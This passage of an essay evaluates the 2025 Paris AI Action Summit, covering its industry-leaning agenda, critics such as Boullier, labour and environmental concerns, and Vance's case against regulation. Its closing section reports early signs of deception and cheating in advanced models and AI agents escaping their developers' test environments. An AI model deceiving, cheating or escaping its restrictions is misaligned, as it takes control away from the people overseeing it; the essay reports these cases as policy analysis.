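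Bouverot answered that the summit should deal with effects people could already observe. One of the organisers made a similar point to members of the French parliament shortly before the event, in a hearing transcribed by the Assemblée nationale. The organiser said the aim after Bletchley Park had been to make AI more concrete, with examples from health, industry, climate and education.

Supporters also pointed to activity away from the main stage. Rebecca Finlay, who runs the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and civil society together, told Axios that the right people were in Paris and having the right conversations (*"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit*, 2025). Laura Caroli, who wrote the CSIS analysis, counted around 100 side events over about ten days, some of them on loss of human control. Experts could exchange ideas at these events but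 could not commit governments to anything there.

Caroli also found that many of the companies that made safety promises in Seoul had kept them. But none used the summit to present its safety rules, and several used it to show new products.

The economist Daron Acemoglu (2025) found the discussions of how to steer AI towards social benefit "like a breath of fresh air" at a time when Silicon Valley and the American government were calling for acceleration. He was also a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report, so not everyone concerned about advanced AI was disappointed with the summit.

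Mark MacCarthy defended the summit more bluntly in Tech Policy Press. He was pleased that it had largely ignored "far-fetched risks", and thought the United States and Britain should have signed the statement because it sidelined speculative dangers. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, read the text similarly but complained in Transformer's *Leaked* (2025) that the draft had nothing in it about the security risks of superintelligent AI.

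### The AI Commission

A French critique, *IA : nos craintes pour la France* ("AI: our fears for France"), found a similar problem in the AI Commission, which had advised Macron the year before. It argued that industry dominated the Commission and that no member was an expert in AI safety. Bouverot co-chaired the Commission before she organised the summit, so its membership may help explain the summit's agenda. People who build or sell AI have good reason to see falling behind foreign competitors as the main danger, and without a safety specialist there may be nobody responsible for challenging that view.

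The Commission had strong links to industry. Its members included Yann LeCun of Meta, Arthur Mensch of Mistral and Cédric O, a former digital minister who had become a Mistral adviser. The French newsletter cafetech describes in *Des milliards pour l'IA... et rien d'autre* how France first favoured regulating AI and then fought parts of the European AI Act, using objections that Mistral and O had raised.

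But "dominated" is harder to establish. The Commission's members also included academics and a trade unionist. One member, Gaël Varoquaux of the research institute Inria, became a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report, although he is best known for his work on machine learning software. Most safety advocates would also support the Commission's proposal for a world organisation to evaluate AI systems.

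### National promotion and foreign dependence

The newsletter cafetech wrote that the summit had turned into a version of Choose France. It predicted that people would remember little except the €109 billion, much of it foreign money. The columnist Parmy Olson likewise wrote that Macron used the summit to pitch French technology.

The organisers hardly denied this. They had told members of parliament that their economic goal was to put France and Europe on the world map of AI, and that they were relying on open-source software and French talent to compete with the United States and China. At a later hearing, also in the records of the Assemblée nationale, a speaker said that French influence among nations was an objective of the summit. Any host country promotes itself to some extent, but the more serious objection is that a government trying to attract AI companies has less reason to press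 them about the dangers of their products.

The French sociologist Dominique Boullier (2025), in *Sommet IA*, rejected the AI race. He wanted Europe to secede from the American and Chinese approach to AI, and considered "sovereignty" too diplomatic a word for this. He thought worldwide governance of AI was impossible after Trump's return, so a stronger Paris statement would not have satisfied him either.

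Boullier begins with how companies make large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A model learns statistical patterns in text and uses them to predict what comes next. Boullier argues that it does not understand what the words refer to, which is why it can produce falsehoods that sound confident. Companies then rely on large numbers of badly paid workers around the world to label data and correct the results. These workers supply the knowledge of meaning that the statistics lack, but the companies hide their contribution.

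Boullier argued that Europe should instead make this human judgement visible by building smaller systems with explicit rules and sources that specialists can check. He gave the example of Xtractis, a French system that produces rules from classified data for an expert to accept or send back. He also saw Europe's many languages as an advantage, because a system that handles them all through English loses the distinctions specific to each. He cited Airbus, the GSM mobile phone standard and the Web as models for an independent European technology.

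Boullier's account of hidden labour holds up better than his technical forecast. He called large language models a temporary stage and believed the race to build bigger ones was headed for failure, but the models have kept improving rapidly. Still, a small system that experts can inspect may be better for a hospital or a court, even if it is less capable. France's policy of large, foreign-financed data centres is close to the opposite of what he proposed.

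### Work, the environment and civil liberties

Christy Hoffman, who leads UNI Global Union, an international federation of service workers' unions, said in Paris that even modest projections showed AI displacing many millions of workers within five years. She said a fair transition was possible "but far from guaranteed". The signatories' answer was their network of observatories, which can measure job losses but cannot retrain or pay people who lose their jobs. The International AI Safety Report presented the outcome as less certain than Hoffman did, since many economists expected new jobs to offset some or even all of the losses.

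More than 120 organisations signed the *Joint statement from civil society for the AI Action Summit* (2025), which demanded that AI systems stay within the planet's ecological limits. Bouverot partly agreed, saying in her opening speech that AI's current path was unsustainable. France also launched a coalition for sustainable AI with UN agencies and 37 technology companies. Macron's other answer was nuclear electricity, which produces little carbon dioxide but does not reduce data centres' use of water and raw materials.

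Caroli noticed that Macron chose intellectual property, creativity and the protection of children to represent the European approach to AI, and left out fundamental rights, which had been central to the European Union's policy since 2020. The University of Oxford's *Expert Comment*, by contrast, includes human rights among the values that the Paris statement reflected. Vance raised surveillance as something authoritarian regimes do with AI, but Boullier gave the example of a private company, Uber, and its opaque collection of data about its drivers.

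### Vance's case against regulation

JD Vance warned against too much caution. "The AI future will not be won by hand-wringing about safety," he told the other leaders, and he welcomed the "deregulatory flavor" of many conversations at the summit. He criticised the European Union's data protection law for burdening small companies and its law on online platforms for pushing American companies towards censorship. He said AI would make workers more productive and would never replace human beings.

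Vance's most substantial argument was about competition. He said that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would help the public or the company. The suspicion is reasonable in principle, because a large company can spread the cost of compliance over more customers than a new one can. thezvi replied that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon had opposed the relevant rules in public and in private. The kind of red lines Tegmark wanted would also have applied mainly to the few companies rich enough to build the most powerful systems.

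Vance had little to attack at the summit itself. The statement was not binding, and Macron had already promised simpler rules. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke straight after Vance, who had left the room. She was also optimistic and announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI. According to CSIS, the American government reportedly disliked the statement's references to diversity, the environment and multilateral cooperation, none of which would have imposed a rule on an AI company.

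### Later evidence on loss of control

A year after the summit, Bengio published the second International AI Safety Report. He told Transformer that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", and pointed to early signs of deception and cheating in advanced models (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026). At the New Delhi summit, Russell again asked governments to pull the brakes (AFP, *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*).

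The evidence was stronger by the end of 2026. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed escapes from their test environments by AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. After these incidents, nobody can reasonably treat an AI system's escape from its developers' restrictions as science fiction. The incidents did not meet the definition of loss of control used by Bengio's experts, because the companies could still stop their systems. They also do not show how likely a permanent loss of control is.

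They also do not show on their own that the organisers chose wrongly in 2025, because nobody knew about them then. It is fairer to judge the organisers by what they could have read at the time. The first safety report described a division among experts about a possible catastrophe and warned that waiting for proof could be dangerous. That was weak support for a ban on advanced AI, but it was enough to justify a single hour of the leaders' time.

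In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office. His call brought the subject back to world leaders' attention, although a politician's concern does not show how large the risk is. A similar agreement in Paris might not have prevented the escapes, which happened even though Anthropic and OpenAI had both signed the voluntary safety commitments in Seoul.
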